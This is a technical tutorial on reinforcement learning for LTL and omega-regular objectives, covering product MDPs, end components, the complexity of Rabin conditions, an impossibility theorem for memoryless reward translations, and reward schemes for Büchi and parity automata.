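Write $\lambda(x)$ for the label of environment state $x$, and $\delta(q, \sigma)$ for the state that a deterministic automaton moves to from $q$ on the letter $\sigma$. A state of the product is a pair $(x, q)$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves to some state $y$ as usual, and the automaton then reads the label of $y$:

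$$p^{\times}\big((y, q') \mid (x, q), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(y \mid x, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, \lambda(y)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The product starts in $(x_0, \delta(q_0, \lambda(x_0)))$ because the automaton has already read the label of the initial state $x_0$. A product transition is accepting if its automaton component is accepting, and the sets $B_i$ and $G_i$ of a Rabin automaton extend to the product in the same way.

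The two-station robot has three positions and its automaton has three states, so there are nine pairs, but the robot can reach only three of them:

| Product state | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| (D, wait for $p$), the start | 0.9 to (P, wait for $d$), accepting; 0.1 to (S, trap) | 0.5 to (P, wait for $d$), accepting; 0.5 stay |
| (P, wait for $d$) | 0.9 to (D, wait for $p$); 0.1 to (S, trap) | 0.5 to (D, wait for $p$); 0.5 stay |
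| (S, trap) | stay | stay |

The only accepting transition leads from (D, wait for $p$) to (P, wait for $d$), and either action can produce it.

Definitions of the product differ slightly. Hahn and colleagues let the automaton read the label of the state the agent is leaving, so the automaton is one step behind and the same robot has seven reachable product states. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and $\omega$-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) attaches labels to transitions instead of states, so that a formula can also include actions, as in "reach the goal without ever using action $a$".

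### Memory and guesses

For the robot, the automaton state adds no information, because the robot's position already determines it. The automaton state does matter in an example from Le and colleagues, in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. Away from the station, the car can either stay where it is or drive there, and from the station it always comes back. A policy that depends only on the car's location fails, even if it chooses at random. If it never sends the car to the station, there are no visits, and if it sends the car there with any fixed positive probability, there are infinitely many visits with probability 1. The automaton distinguishes no visits, one visit and more than one, so a positional policy in the product can drive to the station when the count is zero and stay away once the count is one.

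As Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, the product always has an optimal positional policy. In the original environment, this becomes a policy whose only memory is the automaton state, so remembering more of the past cannot raise the satisfaction probability.

With a limit-deterministic automaton, the agent also has to decide when the automaton takes an $\varepsilon$-transition. Each $\varepsilon$-transition becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. Kazemi and colleagues treat other nondeterministic choices similarly by making each action a pair of an environment action and the automaton's next state.

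Suppose the robot has a third action at P, "park", which keeps it there, and the formula is $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$. Here the extra action is the automaton's jump from "wait" to "committed". If the agent commits while the robot is at D, the robot has to reach P on the next step, and going fast gives it the best chance, 0.9. If the agent goes slow until the robot is at P, then commits and parks, the formula holds with probability 1.

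### End components

An end component is a part of an MDP in which the agent can stay forever. It consists of a set $T$ of states and, for each state in $T$, a non-empty set of allowed actions, with two conditions:

- No allowed action has any chance of leading out of $T$.
- From every state in $T$, the allowed actions can lead to every other state in $T$.

The robot's product has two end components. The first consists of (D, wait for $p$) and (P, wait for $d$), with "slow" as the only allowed action because "fast" can lead to the stairs. The second consists of (S, trap) alone.

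An end component is accepting if its transitions together meet the acceptance condition. For a Büchi automaton, at least one of them must be accepting. For a Rabin automaton, there must be a pair $(B_i, G_i)$ such that the component contains no transition from $B_i$ and at least one from $G_i$. The robot's first component is accepting and its second is not. The petrol-station product has five end components, and the only accepting one is the state in which the car has made one visit and stays away.

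### Why acceptance reduces to reachability

An MDP has finitely many state-action pairs, so on every infinite run the agent uses at least one pair infinitely often. Let $I$ be the set of all pairs it uses infinitely often. With probability 1, $I$ forms an end component. If a pair in $I$ leads to some state $z$ with probability $c > 0$, the chance of missing $z$ on $N$ successive uses is $(1-c)^N$, which goes to 0 as $N$ grows, so the run visits $z$ infinitely often. The states in $I$ are also connected, because from some point on the run uses only pairs in $I$ and keeps returning to each of them.

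By the same argument, every transition that these pairs can produce occurs infinitely often in the run. Büchi and Rabin conditions depend only on the transitions that a run takes infinitely often. So, with probability 1, a run is accepting exactly when the set $I$ it settles in is an accepting end component.

Staying inside an accepting end component does not guarantee acceptance. If the robot could also park at D, the component containing both stations would still be accepting, but a robot that parked at D forever would end up in a smaller component with no accepting transition.

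However, the agent can choose where to settle. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy that tours an end component by taking a shortest path to each state in turn. If the component has $\ell$ states and its smallest positive transition probability is $\alpha$, a tour follows the planned paths with probability at least $\alpha^{\ell^2}$. This bound can be tiny, but it is the same for every attempt, so the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. For the robot, $\ell = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the bound is 1/16. If a state has several allowed actions, the agent can use them all by alternating between them.

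An agent that has reached an accepting end component can therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1 from then on, and an accepting run that never reaches one has probability 0. Writing $U$ for the union of all accepting end components,

$$\max_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi) = \max_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{reach } U),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all policies. The equation holds for deterministic automata and for automata that are good for MDPs.

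### The algorithm for a known environment

If the transition probabilities are known, the computation has two stages. The first finds the maximal end components, meaning those that no larger one contains. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) gives the basic method, which in terms of states and actions works as follows:

1. Split the graph of the product into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. These are the candidates.
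2. In each candidate, delete every action that could lead out of it.
3. If nothing had to be deleted, the candidate is a maximal end component. Otherwise, split what remains into strongly connected components again and return to step 2, dropping any state that has no actions left.

In the robot's product, the two stations form one candidate and the stairs form another. Step 2 deletes "fast" at both stations. The stations are still connected without it, so the next round confirms their candidate.

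With a Büchi automaton, it is then enough to keep the maximal end components that contain an accepting transition. With a Rabin automaton, a maximal end component can contain transitions from $B_i$ and still have a smaller accepting end component inside it. For each pair, the algorithm therefore deletes every action that could produce a transition from $B_i$, finds the maximal end components of what remains, and keeps those that contain a transition from $G_i$. In the parking robot example, with the one-state Rabin automaton for $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, every action except "park" can leave the robot somewhere other than P. Only "park" remains after the deletion, and P with "park" is the only accepting end component.

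The second stage computes the highest probability $v(z)$ of reaching $U$ from each product state $z$. Inside $U$ it is 1. Elsewhere,

$$v(z) = \max_a \sum_{z'} p^{\times}(z' \mid z, a)\, v(z').$$

Suppose the robot starts at a door, E, and must pass the stairs once to reach D. "Fast" takes it to D with probability 0.9 and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.1. "Careful" takes it to D with probability 0.6, leaves it at the door with probability 0.35, and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.05. Then $v(E) = \max(0.9,\; 0.6 + 0.35\,v(E)) = 12/13$, or about 0.92, so "careful" is the better choice.

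The equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. For example, if the robot could also wait at the door, $v(E) = 1$ would solve them too, since waiting leaves the value unchanged. Linear programming finds the smallest solution in polynomial time. A policy read from this solution must also make progress toward D, because waiting at the door would have the same value as "careful" but never get the robot to D.

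### What it costs

Complexity analyses of this problem usually represent an MDP as a graph whose vertices are its states and state-action pairs. Let $n$ be the number of vertices, $m$ the number of edges, and $b$ the total size of the sets in the acceptance condition. The bounds below are for finding the states from which the agent can satisfy the condition with probability 1. Finding these states does not require linear programming.

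A Büchi condition requires one computation of the maximal end components plus $O(b)$ time, and a Rabin condition with $k$ pairs requires $k$ such computations. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives a randomised algorithm that finds the components in expected time $\widetilde{O}(m)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, improving on the earlier bound of $O(m \cdot n^{2/3})$. Büchi conditions therefore take expected time $\widetilde{O}(m + b)$, and Rabin conditions take about $k$ times as long. Here $m$ refers to the product, which can be very large if the automaton is large.

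Tools for very large products use symbolic algorithms, which work on compact descriptions of whole sets of states. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) deletes useless actions while still searching for connected components. It has the same worst-case complexity as earlier symbolic methods, but it solved 19 more of 368 benchmark problems than the best of them and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that earlier methods could solve.

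The factor $k$ is specific to Rabin conditions. The 2019 algorithm handles Streett conditions in time $\widetilde{O}(m + b)$ regardless of the number of pairs. Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) gave two lower bounds to show that Rabin conditions really are harder, each resting on an unproved assumption:

- No algorithm that avoids fast matrix multiplication can multiply two $n \times n$ Boolean matrices in time $O(n^{3-\epsilon})$ for any $\epsilon > 0$. If so, no such algorithm can solve the Rabin problem in time $O((k \cdot n^2)^{1-\epsilon})$.
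- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that testing whether a logical formula can be made true takes close to $2^N$ steps for $N$ variables when its clauses are long enough. If so, no algorithm of any kind can solve the Rabin problem in time $O(m^{2-\epsilon})$ when the number of pairs grows with the MDP.

The proof of the second bound assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the strong version implies. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the algorithms, with a computer-checked proof. The bound could still be true, since, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The proof of the bound uses an intermediate problem, in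 which we are given two lists of short 0/1 vectors and must find one vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. Anyone who still conjectures that this takes roughly quadratic time can keep the bound, but the strong hypothesis no longer supports that conjecture.

Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two other standard assumptions in the same month, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths. She does not list the matrix assumption as refuted, and her algorithm relies on fast matrix multiplication, which that assumption excludes. The support for the first bound is therefore unchanged, but the bound does not apply to algorithms that use fast matrix multiplication.

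### When the probabilities are unknown

Finding the end components requires only a list of which transitions are possible. Le and colleagues use this fact to handle an intermediate case in which the agent knows that list but not the probabilities. The robot's product has the same two end components whether "fast" causes a fall once in ten crossings or once in a thousand. The reachability stage does require the probabilities, since "careful" is better than "fast" at the door only because 12/13 is greater than 0.9.

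A learner usually doesn't even have the list of possible outcomes for each action. If "fast" causes a fall with probability 0.01 on each crossing, the chance of making 100 fast crossings without a fall is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A learner that had seen no falls in those crossings would include "fast" in the accepting component, although a robot that always goes fast satisfies the formula with probability 0.

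The product can also contain dead ends that the environment lacks. Without the stairs, the parking robot can always travel between the stations, but if it commits too early, its automaton stays in the trap forever. Kazemi and colleagues point out that this is a problem for learning without restarts, because convergence proofs for average-reward methods commonly assume that every state can be reached from every other.

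A model-free learner never builds the graph, so it cannot search it for components. It can still run the automaton alongside the environment, because this requires only the labels it observes. After each step, this gives the learner its current product state and shows whether the last transition was accepting. Its reward has to come from this information. The robot takes the accepting transition each time it arrives at P from D, whether it went slow or fast.

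## Why rewards read directly from a Rabin automaton fail

Rewarding transitions in $G$ and penalizing transitions in $B$ does not work for a Rabin pair $(B, G)$, whatever values are chosen. The scheme is appealing because the pair requires the agent to take transitions in $G$ infinitely often and transitions in $B$ only finitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, so a working scheme would provide rewards for all of them.

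### One reward function for each pair

Sadigh and colleagues proposed the scheme in 2014. For an automaton with $k$ pairs, they define $k$ reward functions on the product MDP. With acceptance on transitions, the function for pair $i$ is

$$\rho_i(e) = \begin{cases} -R_- & \text{if } e \in B_i \\ R_+ & \text{if } e \in G_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner runs $k$ times, once with each reward function, producing $k$ policies. Fixing a policy leaves no choices in the product, so the product's strongly connected components determine whether the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The paper's main theorem is that at least one of the $k$ policies passes this check if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

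The experiments looked encouraging, but both used automata with only one Rabin pair, so neither tested what happens with several. In the first, an agent on a grid of 25 cells had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third, which is the two-station robot's formula with different letters. The product had 150 states, the reward and penalty were both 500, and 600 trials of 200 steps were enough to find a satisfying policy. In the second, a model of two road junctions whose product had 11,840 states, learning improved a signal controller that the researchers had computed from approximate traffic data.

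The proof relies on a proposition, which the paper doesn't prove, that a policy succeeds with probability 1 only if all its runs meet the same Rabin pair. The proposition is false, because a policy can also succeed with probability 1 by meeting one pair on some runs and another pair on the rest.

### Two pairs and one step of chance

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues built a counterexample on a grid of two rows and two columns. The other cell in the starting cell's row carries the label $g_0$, the other cell in its column carries $g_1$, and the diagonal cell carries $b$. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. The action "go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The formula is

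$$\mathsf{G}\neg b \wedge (\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}g_0 \vee \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}g_1).$$

The solution is to go once and then rest wherever one lands, which succeeds with probability 1.

Now take the reward function for the pair that represents $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}g_0$. Resting at $g_1$ brings a fine at every step, and so does the trap that follows a visit to $b$. An agent at $g_1$ therefore has nothing to lose in the long run by going again, since it returns to the start with probability $1-p$ and gets another try. The best policy for this pair rests only at $g_0$. Its probability of success $x$ satisfies

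$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

For the other pair, the best policy rests only at $g_1$, and its probability of success is

$$y = (1-p) + p^2 y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 1/2$, both are 2/3. The scheme returns two policies that each fail a third of the time, although a perfect policy exists.

A larger penalty makes this worse. Let $p = 1/2$, $R_+ = 1$ and $R_- = R$. Under the reward for $g_0$, the perfect policy earns 1 per step half the time and loses $R$ per step otherwise, for an average of $(1-R)/2$. The policy that rests only at $g_0$ averages $(2-R)/3$, which is higher by $(1+R)/6$. The scheme fails because it fixes a pair before the agent's first move, while the pair that the perfect policy satisfies depends on later random transitions.

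Hahn and colleagues also found a failure with a single pair whose set $B$ is empty. In their example, one action guarantees success and another is risky. The policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action whenever it succeeds with probability above 1/2. This is a known weakness of average rewards, which measure how often the agent succeeds, and it can be fixed for Büchi conditions.

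Adding the two reward functions together fixes the two-pair problem on the grid. Resting at $g_0$ or $g_1$ then earns $1-R$ per step, while $b$ earns $-2R$ per step, so the best policy goes once and rests. But in an environment where the agent could move back and forth between $g_0$ and $g_1$, doing so would also earn $1-R$ per step, even though it violates the formula.

### The impossibility theorem

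Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no assignment of rewards works for Rabin automata in general if the rewards depend only on what the automaton does.

A memoryless reward translation assigns a reward to every transition of the automaton. It is called memoryless because the reward uses no memory beyond the automaton's state, which the policy can also use as memory. The translation may have parameters, such as the discount factor or the size of a penalty, which may depend on the environment. For every MDP, some choice of parameters must make the reward rank policies by their satisfaction probability, up to an arbitrarily small error.

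An objective is a way of combining rewards into one number. It is convex if randomising between optimal positional policies at every step is also optimal. Discounted reward is convex because, in each state, optimal positional policies use only actions with the highest value, and so does any random mixture of them.

A set of transitions is recurring if, on some word, the automaton takes exactly these transitions infinitely often. A recurring set is accepting if it meets the acceptance condition and rejecting otherwise.

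The theorem is that a memoryless translation to a convex objective can exist only if the accepting and rejecting recurring sets are each closed under union. This means that any recurring union of accepting sets must be accepting, and any recurring union of rejecting sets must be rejecting.

The proof uses an environment in which the agent freely chooses each letter, so it can produce any word. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be accepting sets whose union is recurring. One policy eventually stays in $E_1$ forever and another in $E_2$. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1, so both must earn the maximum reward. By convexity, a policy that randomises between them at every step also earns the maximum. With suitable policies for $E_1$ and $E_2$, this mixture takes every transition in $E_1 \cup E_2$ infinitely often. The union must therefore be accepting, since otherwise a policy with satisfaction probability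 0 would earn the maximum. For rejecting sets, the same argument works with the minimum.

The simplest example of this failure is the formula $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}a \vee \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}b$, "eventually always $a$, or eventually always $b$". Suppose an agent presses button $a$ or button $b$ at every step, and the label is the button it pressed. A Rabin automaton for the formula needs only one state, with a loop for each letter. One Rabin pair has the $a$ loop in $G$ and the $b$ loop in $B$, and the other pair swaps them. As sets of loops taken infinitely often, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are accepting, but their union is rejecting.

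Since the automaton has only one state, the reward can depend only on the letter. Pressing $a$ forever and pressing $b$ forever both satisfy the formula, so with average reward the two letters must have the same reward. Every policy then gets the same average reward, including one that flips a coin at each step and satisfies the formula with probability 0. Giving each letter its own discount factor doesn't help, because the value of any mixture still lies between the values of always pressing $a$ and always pressing $b$.

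In the published version, Hahn and colleagues count average reward among the convex objectives, which isn't right in general. Suppose the automaton has a second state, so that it remembers the last button, and the agent earns 1 for repeating a button and loses 10 for changing. "Always $a$" and "always $b$" both average 1, because each changes button at most once. The coin-flipping agent averages $-4.5$. They also define recurring sets by states, so this two-state automaton fails the test even though penalizing changes of button can work for it. Defining the sets by transitions avoids both problems. Two accepting sets with a recurring union then share a state of the automaton, and the agent can alternate there between complete loops. The average of such a mixture lies between the averages of the loops, so the impossibility still holds for average reward.

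### Which acceptance conditions pass

The rejecting sets of a Rabin automaton are always closed under union, so the problem comes only from the accepting sets. A rejecting set either meets $B_i$ or misses $G_i$, for every $i$. If any of the rejecting sets in a union meets $B_i$, so does the union. Otherwise they all miss $G_i$, and so does the union.

Negating all the rewards also shows the difficulty. The learner then looks for the policy with the lowest probability of satisfying the formula, which is the best policy for the formula's complement. Discounted and average rewards always have an optimal positional policy, so a memoryless translation works only if the complement has one too. In the two-button example, the complement is to press both buttons infinitely often. This requires memory, because with one environment state and one automaton state, a positional policy presses the same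 button forever.

The table gives Hahn and colleagues' results for deterministic automata. A generalised co-Büchi condition requires that, for at least one of several sets of transitions, the run eventually stops taking any transition in that set.

| Condition | Accepting sets closed under union? | Rejecting sets closed under union? | Positional policies enough? | Positional policies enough for the complement? | Memoryless translation? |
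|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Co-Büchi | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalised Büchi | yes | not always | not always | yes | not always |
| Generalised co-Büchi | not always | yes | yes | not always | not always |
| Streett | yes | not always | not always | yes | not always |
| Rabin | not always | yes | yes | not always | not always |

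These results concern automata, and a formula can have one automaton that fails and another that passes. For example, the formula for the robot's two recurring visits, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$, has a one-state generalised Büchi automaton that fails because the reward can depend only on the current letter. The formula also has a Büchi automaton that passes, which alternates between waiting for $d$ and waiting for $p$.

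Shao cites the theorem as showing that turning a Rabin condition into a reward is difficult, if not impossible. That is true for rewards without extra memory on automata with several pairs. A single Rabin pair always passes the theorem's test, because it is a parity condition with priority 1 on the transitions in $B$, 2 on the remaining ones in $G$ and 3 on the rest.

### Discounting for a single pair

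Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, gave a reward scheme for a single pair that uses three discount factors, $\gamma_B < \gamma_G < \gamma < 1$. A visit to $G$ earns $1 - \gamma_G$, and the agent discounts everything after it by $\gamma_G$. A visit to $B$ earns nothing and brings the stronger discount $\gamma_B$. All other steps earn nothing and bring the weakest discount, $\gamma$. If all three factors approach 1 in such a way that

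$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_G} \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-\gamma_G}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0,$$

the value of every positional policy in the product approaches its satisfaction probability.

The experiments used $\gamma_B = 0.99$, $\gamma_G = 0.9999$ and $\gamma = 0.999999$. Each visit to $G$ moves the value slightly towards 1, and each visit to $B$ moves it towards 0 with a hundred times the weight. An agent that visits $G$ every tenth step and never visits $B$ has a value of about 0.92 at each visit to $G$. If it alternates between $G$ and $B$, the value is about 0.01.

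Bozkurt and colleagues developed the scheme for stochastic games, in which an opponent chooses the action in some states. The agent maximizes the satisfaction probability it can guarantee against any opponent. Limit-deterministic automata generally don't work here, because an opponent can wait for the automaton's guess and then make it wrong. With one Rabin pair, both players have optimal positional policies, and the agent can learn its own with minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning that assumes the opponent always chooses the action with the lowest value.

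For $k$ pairs, Bozkurt and colleagues make $k$ copies of the product, one per pair, and let the agent jump between them. Every jump counts as a visit to $B$, so a successful run can jump only finitely often. On the four-cell grid, the agent can now move first and then jump to the copy for the cell where it landed. The copy number is memory that the automaton lacks, so this doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem. Without an opponent, the construction doesn't reduce the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, because every accepting end component satisfies at least one pair.

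With an opponent, the copies give only a lower bound on the agent's probability of winning. The bound is the probability of reaching a state from which the agent can win with one fixed pair. Suppose the opponent repeatedly chooses between states $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first pair requires infinitely many visits to $s_1$, and the second requires infinitely many to $s_2$ but only finitely many to $s_1$. One of the pairs always holds, but the opponent can prevent any single pair fixed in advance from holding, so the bound is 0 although the true value is 1. Deciding who wins a stochastic game with many Rabin pairs is NP-complete, so an exact reduction to one pair would probably need exponentially many states. The copies increase the number of states only linearly.

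The bound can still be useful. In one test, a robot on a 25-cell grid had to visit two kinds of cell infinitely often and eventually stay within one of two safe zones, while an opponent could push it sideways. The Rabin automaton for this task had two pairs. After 128,000 episodes, the robot had learned to keep to the lower part of the grid, where the opponent could not force it out of the safe cells.

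### Parity automata

A parity automaton avoids the loss by building the extra memory into its states. For the two buttons, Hahn and colleagues note that the smallest Rabin automaton with acceptance on transitions has one state and the smallest parity automaton has two. The second state lets the automaton record the last button pressed, so it can label each change of button with 1 and each repetition with 2. The smallest number that appears infinitely often is then even exactly when the changes eventually stop. In general, converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can increase the number of states factorially.

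Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, extends the discounting idea to these automata. With the convention that the smallest recurring number must be even, a transition with number $c$ gets

$$\text{discount } 1 - \varepsilon^{c+1} \qquad \text{and reward} \qquad \begin{cases} \varepsilon^{c+1} & \text{if } c \text{ is even} \\ 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is odd.} \end{cases}$$

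Even numbers move the value towards 1 and odd numbers towards 0, and each number has $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of the next larger one. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the smallest recurring number therefore outweighs all the others, and anything that happens only finitely often stops affecting the value. The value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability in both MDPs and stochastic games.

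This makes learning slow. With seven numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor closest to 1 is $1 - 10^{-14}$. Bozkurt therefore has the learner start with a version of the product that distinguishes few numbers and add distinctions only when it meets numbers that require them.

### A reward machine that keeps a record

Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with enough memory, every deterministic Rabin objective has an exact translation into average reward. Attaching fixed rewards to the environment's transitions isn't enough. In the petrol-station example, a car that visits once and then stays away has the same average reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change an infinite average. Le and colleagues instead use a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads each transition of the environment and emits a reward that depends on the automaton's own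 state.

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then list accepting end components in which every state has exactly one allowed action. An agent that stays in such a component visits all its states infinitely often, so it can't remain in a non-accepting part of the component. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent is in a listed component and takes the listed action. If the agent deviates, the reward is 0 from then on. The machine needs only the automaton's states and one extra sink state.

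For the two-station robot, the list contains one component, which consists of the two stations with the action "slow". A robot that always goes slow earns 1 at every step. A robot that goes fast once and then always slow satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, but its average reward is 0. A policy's average reward can therefore be lower than its probability of satisfying the formula, but never higher.

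If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records them as they occur. Its state is a triple $(q, f, E)$, where $q$ is the automaton's state, $f$ is a flag and $E$ is the set of product transitions seen so far. The machine computes its current list of components from $E$ and gives a reward of 1 whenever the flag is up and the agent is in one of them. Deviating from the listed action lowers the flag, and discovering a new transition raises it again, since the list may have changed.

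The list can be wrong at first. If the robot always goes fast, both stations with the action "fast" look like an accepting component until the first fall, and the machine gives a reward for it. But an agent that stays in a component forever uses each of the component's actions infinitely often, so every possible outcome eventually appears with probability 1. The robot therefore eventually falls, the false component disappears from the list, and the average reward is 0.

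Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\Pr_\pi(\varphi)$ for its satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues prove two facts:

- For every policy $\pi$, $J(\pi) \le \Pr_\pi(\varphi)$.
- For every policy $\pi$, some policy $\pi'$ has $J(\pi') \ge \Pr_\pi(\varphi)$.

The policy $\pi'$ copies $\pi$ until it enters a true component of the required kind and then follows the listed actions. The two facts together imply that the best average reward equals the best satisfaction probability. Any policy that maximises the average reward therefore maximises the satisfaction probability, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability.

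This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers rewards that depend only on the automaton's transitions. Here the reward also depends on the environment's states and on every transition the agent has seen. The result is therefore also compatible with Jothimurugan's, which covers finite-memory schemes that read only the relevant observations. It answers the question he left open by showing that a scheme tailored to the environment's states and actions exists.

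The record $E$ can make the machine very large. The reachable part of the robot's product has only 10 possible transitions, but these have 1,024 subsets, and each further transition doubles that number. Kazemi and colleagues later found that a reward machine with the structure of a Büchi automaton is enough in a narrower setting, where the requirement stays satisfied whatever finite history comes first and the agent can get from every state to every other.

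## Rewards that work with Büchi automata

A Büchi condition has no transitions to avoid, and every deterministic Büchi automaton passes the test that Rabin automata can fail. So rewards that depend only on the automaton's transitions can work, but the obvious choice of giving the same reward for every accepting transition does not.

### The same reward for every accepting transition

Suppose the two-station robot earns 1 whenever its automaton takes the accepting transition, which happens when it arrives at P from D. Let $c$ be the expected value of $\gamma^{T-1}$ for one crossing, where $T$ is the number of steps the crossing takes and a fall counts as 0. The values at the two stations are then

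$$V_D = c\,(1 + \gamma V_P), \qquad V_P = c\,\gamma V_D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_D = \frac{c}{1 - c^2\gamma^2}.$$

For "fast", $c = 0.9$. For "slow", $c = 0.5 + 0.5\gamma c$, which gives $c = 0.5/(1 - 0.5\gamma)$. A larger $c$ raises the value at both stations, so the choice again depends only on a single crossing. The learner prefers "fast" when $\gamma < 8/9$, the same threshold as with a reward at every arrival. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the value is 1.87 for "fast" and 1.50 for "slow". At $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 3.35 for "fast" and 5.25 for "slow".

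A larger $\gamma$ fixes this example but doesn't fix the scheme in general. Suppose there is also a lift at D. With probability 0.1 it breaks down and traps the robot at D forever. Otherwise it takes the robot in one step to another floor with its own stations D and P, where every crossing is safe and takes one step. Taking the lift satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and going slow satisfies it with probability 1. But the lift is worth $0.9\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is more than "slow" for every $\gamma$ above about 0.62. Since "fast" beats "slow" for every $\gamma$ below 8/9, no discount factor makes "slow" the best choice. Maximizing average reward doesn't help either, because the lift earns an average of 0.45 per step and "slow" earns 0.25.

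In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) call an early method based on limit-deterministic automata technically flawed. The method combines a constant reward with a constant discount factor.

### A sink behind every accepting transition

A sound scheme must reward the agent for taking accepting transitions infinitely often, regardless of how frequently it takes them. Hahn and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding an absorbing sink state to the product MDP. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues as before. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and 0 otherwise.

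A run with $n$ accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability $1 - \zeta^n$. This is 1 if $n$ is infinite, and close to 0 if $n$ is much smaller than $1/(1-\zeta)$. A robot that always goes slow therefore reaches the sink with probability 1. If it always goes fast, its probability $x$ of reaching the sink from D satisfies

$$x = 0.9\,\big((1-\zeta) + \zeta \cdot 0.9\,x\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{0.9\,(1-\zeta)}{1 - 0.81\,\zeta}.$$

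At $\zeta = 0.99$ this is about 0.045. It is $0.81(1-\zeta)/(1-0.81\zeta)$, or about 0.04, from P, where the robot has one more crossing to survive. The lift gets 0.9, which is exactly its satisfaction probability.

The proof that a large enough $\zeta$ always works compares two probabilities for each positional policy in the product. Let $a$ be the probability that the policy produces an accepting run, and $p_\zeta$ the probability that it reaches the sink. With probability 1, a run that avoids the sink would eventually settle in a part of the product that it never leaves. If that part contains an accepting transition, the run gets infinitely many draws in the lottery and reaches the sink with probability 1. If not, it can reach the sink only through accepting transitions taken on the way. Let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles. Each gives a chance of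 $1-\zeta$, so

$$a \;\le\; p_\zeta \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

For the fast robot, $f = 0.9/0.19 \approx 4.7$, and the bound at $\zeta = 0.99$ is 0.047, close to the true 0.045.

There are finitely many positional policies, so the highest satisfaction probability exceeds the next highest by some gap $\delta > 0$. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f$ of any policy from any state. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$, the error is too small to rank a worse policy above the best one, so the policy most likely to reach the sink is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

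If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every $\zeta$ strictly between 0 and 1 works in principle, since a policy with any chance of failing has some chance of missing the sink. If no policy does, a small $\zeta$ can favor the wrong policy. Suppose the robot can either cross the stairs once, with probability 0.9 of reaching a pair of stations where it can go slow, or enter a corridor where it completes exactly 30 round trips before the floor gives way. At $\zeta = 0.9$ the corridor leads to the sink with probability $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$, so the learner chooses the corridor, even though it is certain to fail there. At $\zeta = 0.99$ that probability drops to 0.26, and the learner chooses the stairs. The stairs rank higher from about $\zeta = 0.93$, and the condition in the proof guarantees this ranking above 0.97.

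### How the choice of ζ decides success

Even when every $\zeta$ works in theory, a learner with limited experience may need a high value. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a 41-state model called "deferred", in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads through a chain of states whose transitions are all accepting, but the chain ends in a component with no accepting transitions. Action $b$ leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a component that has them. So $a$ satisfies the formula with probability 0 and $b$ with probability 1.

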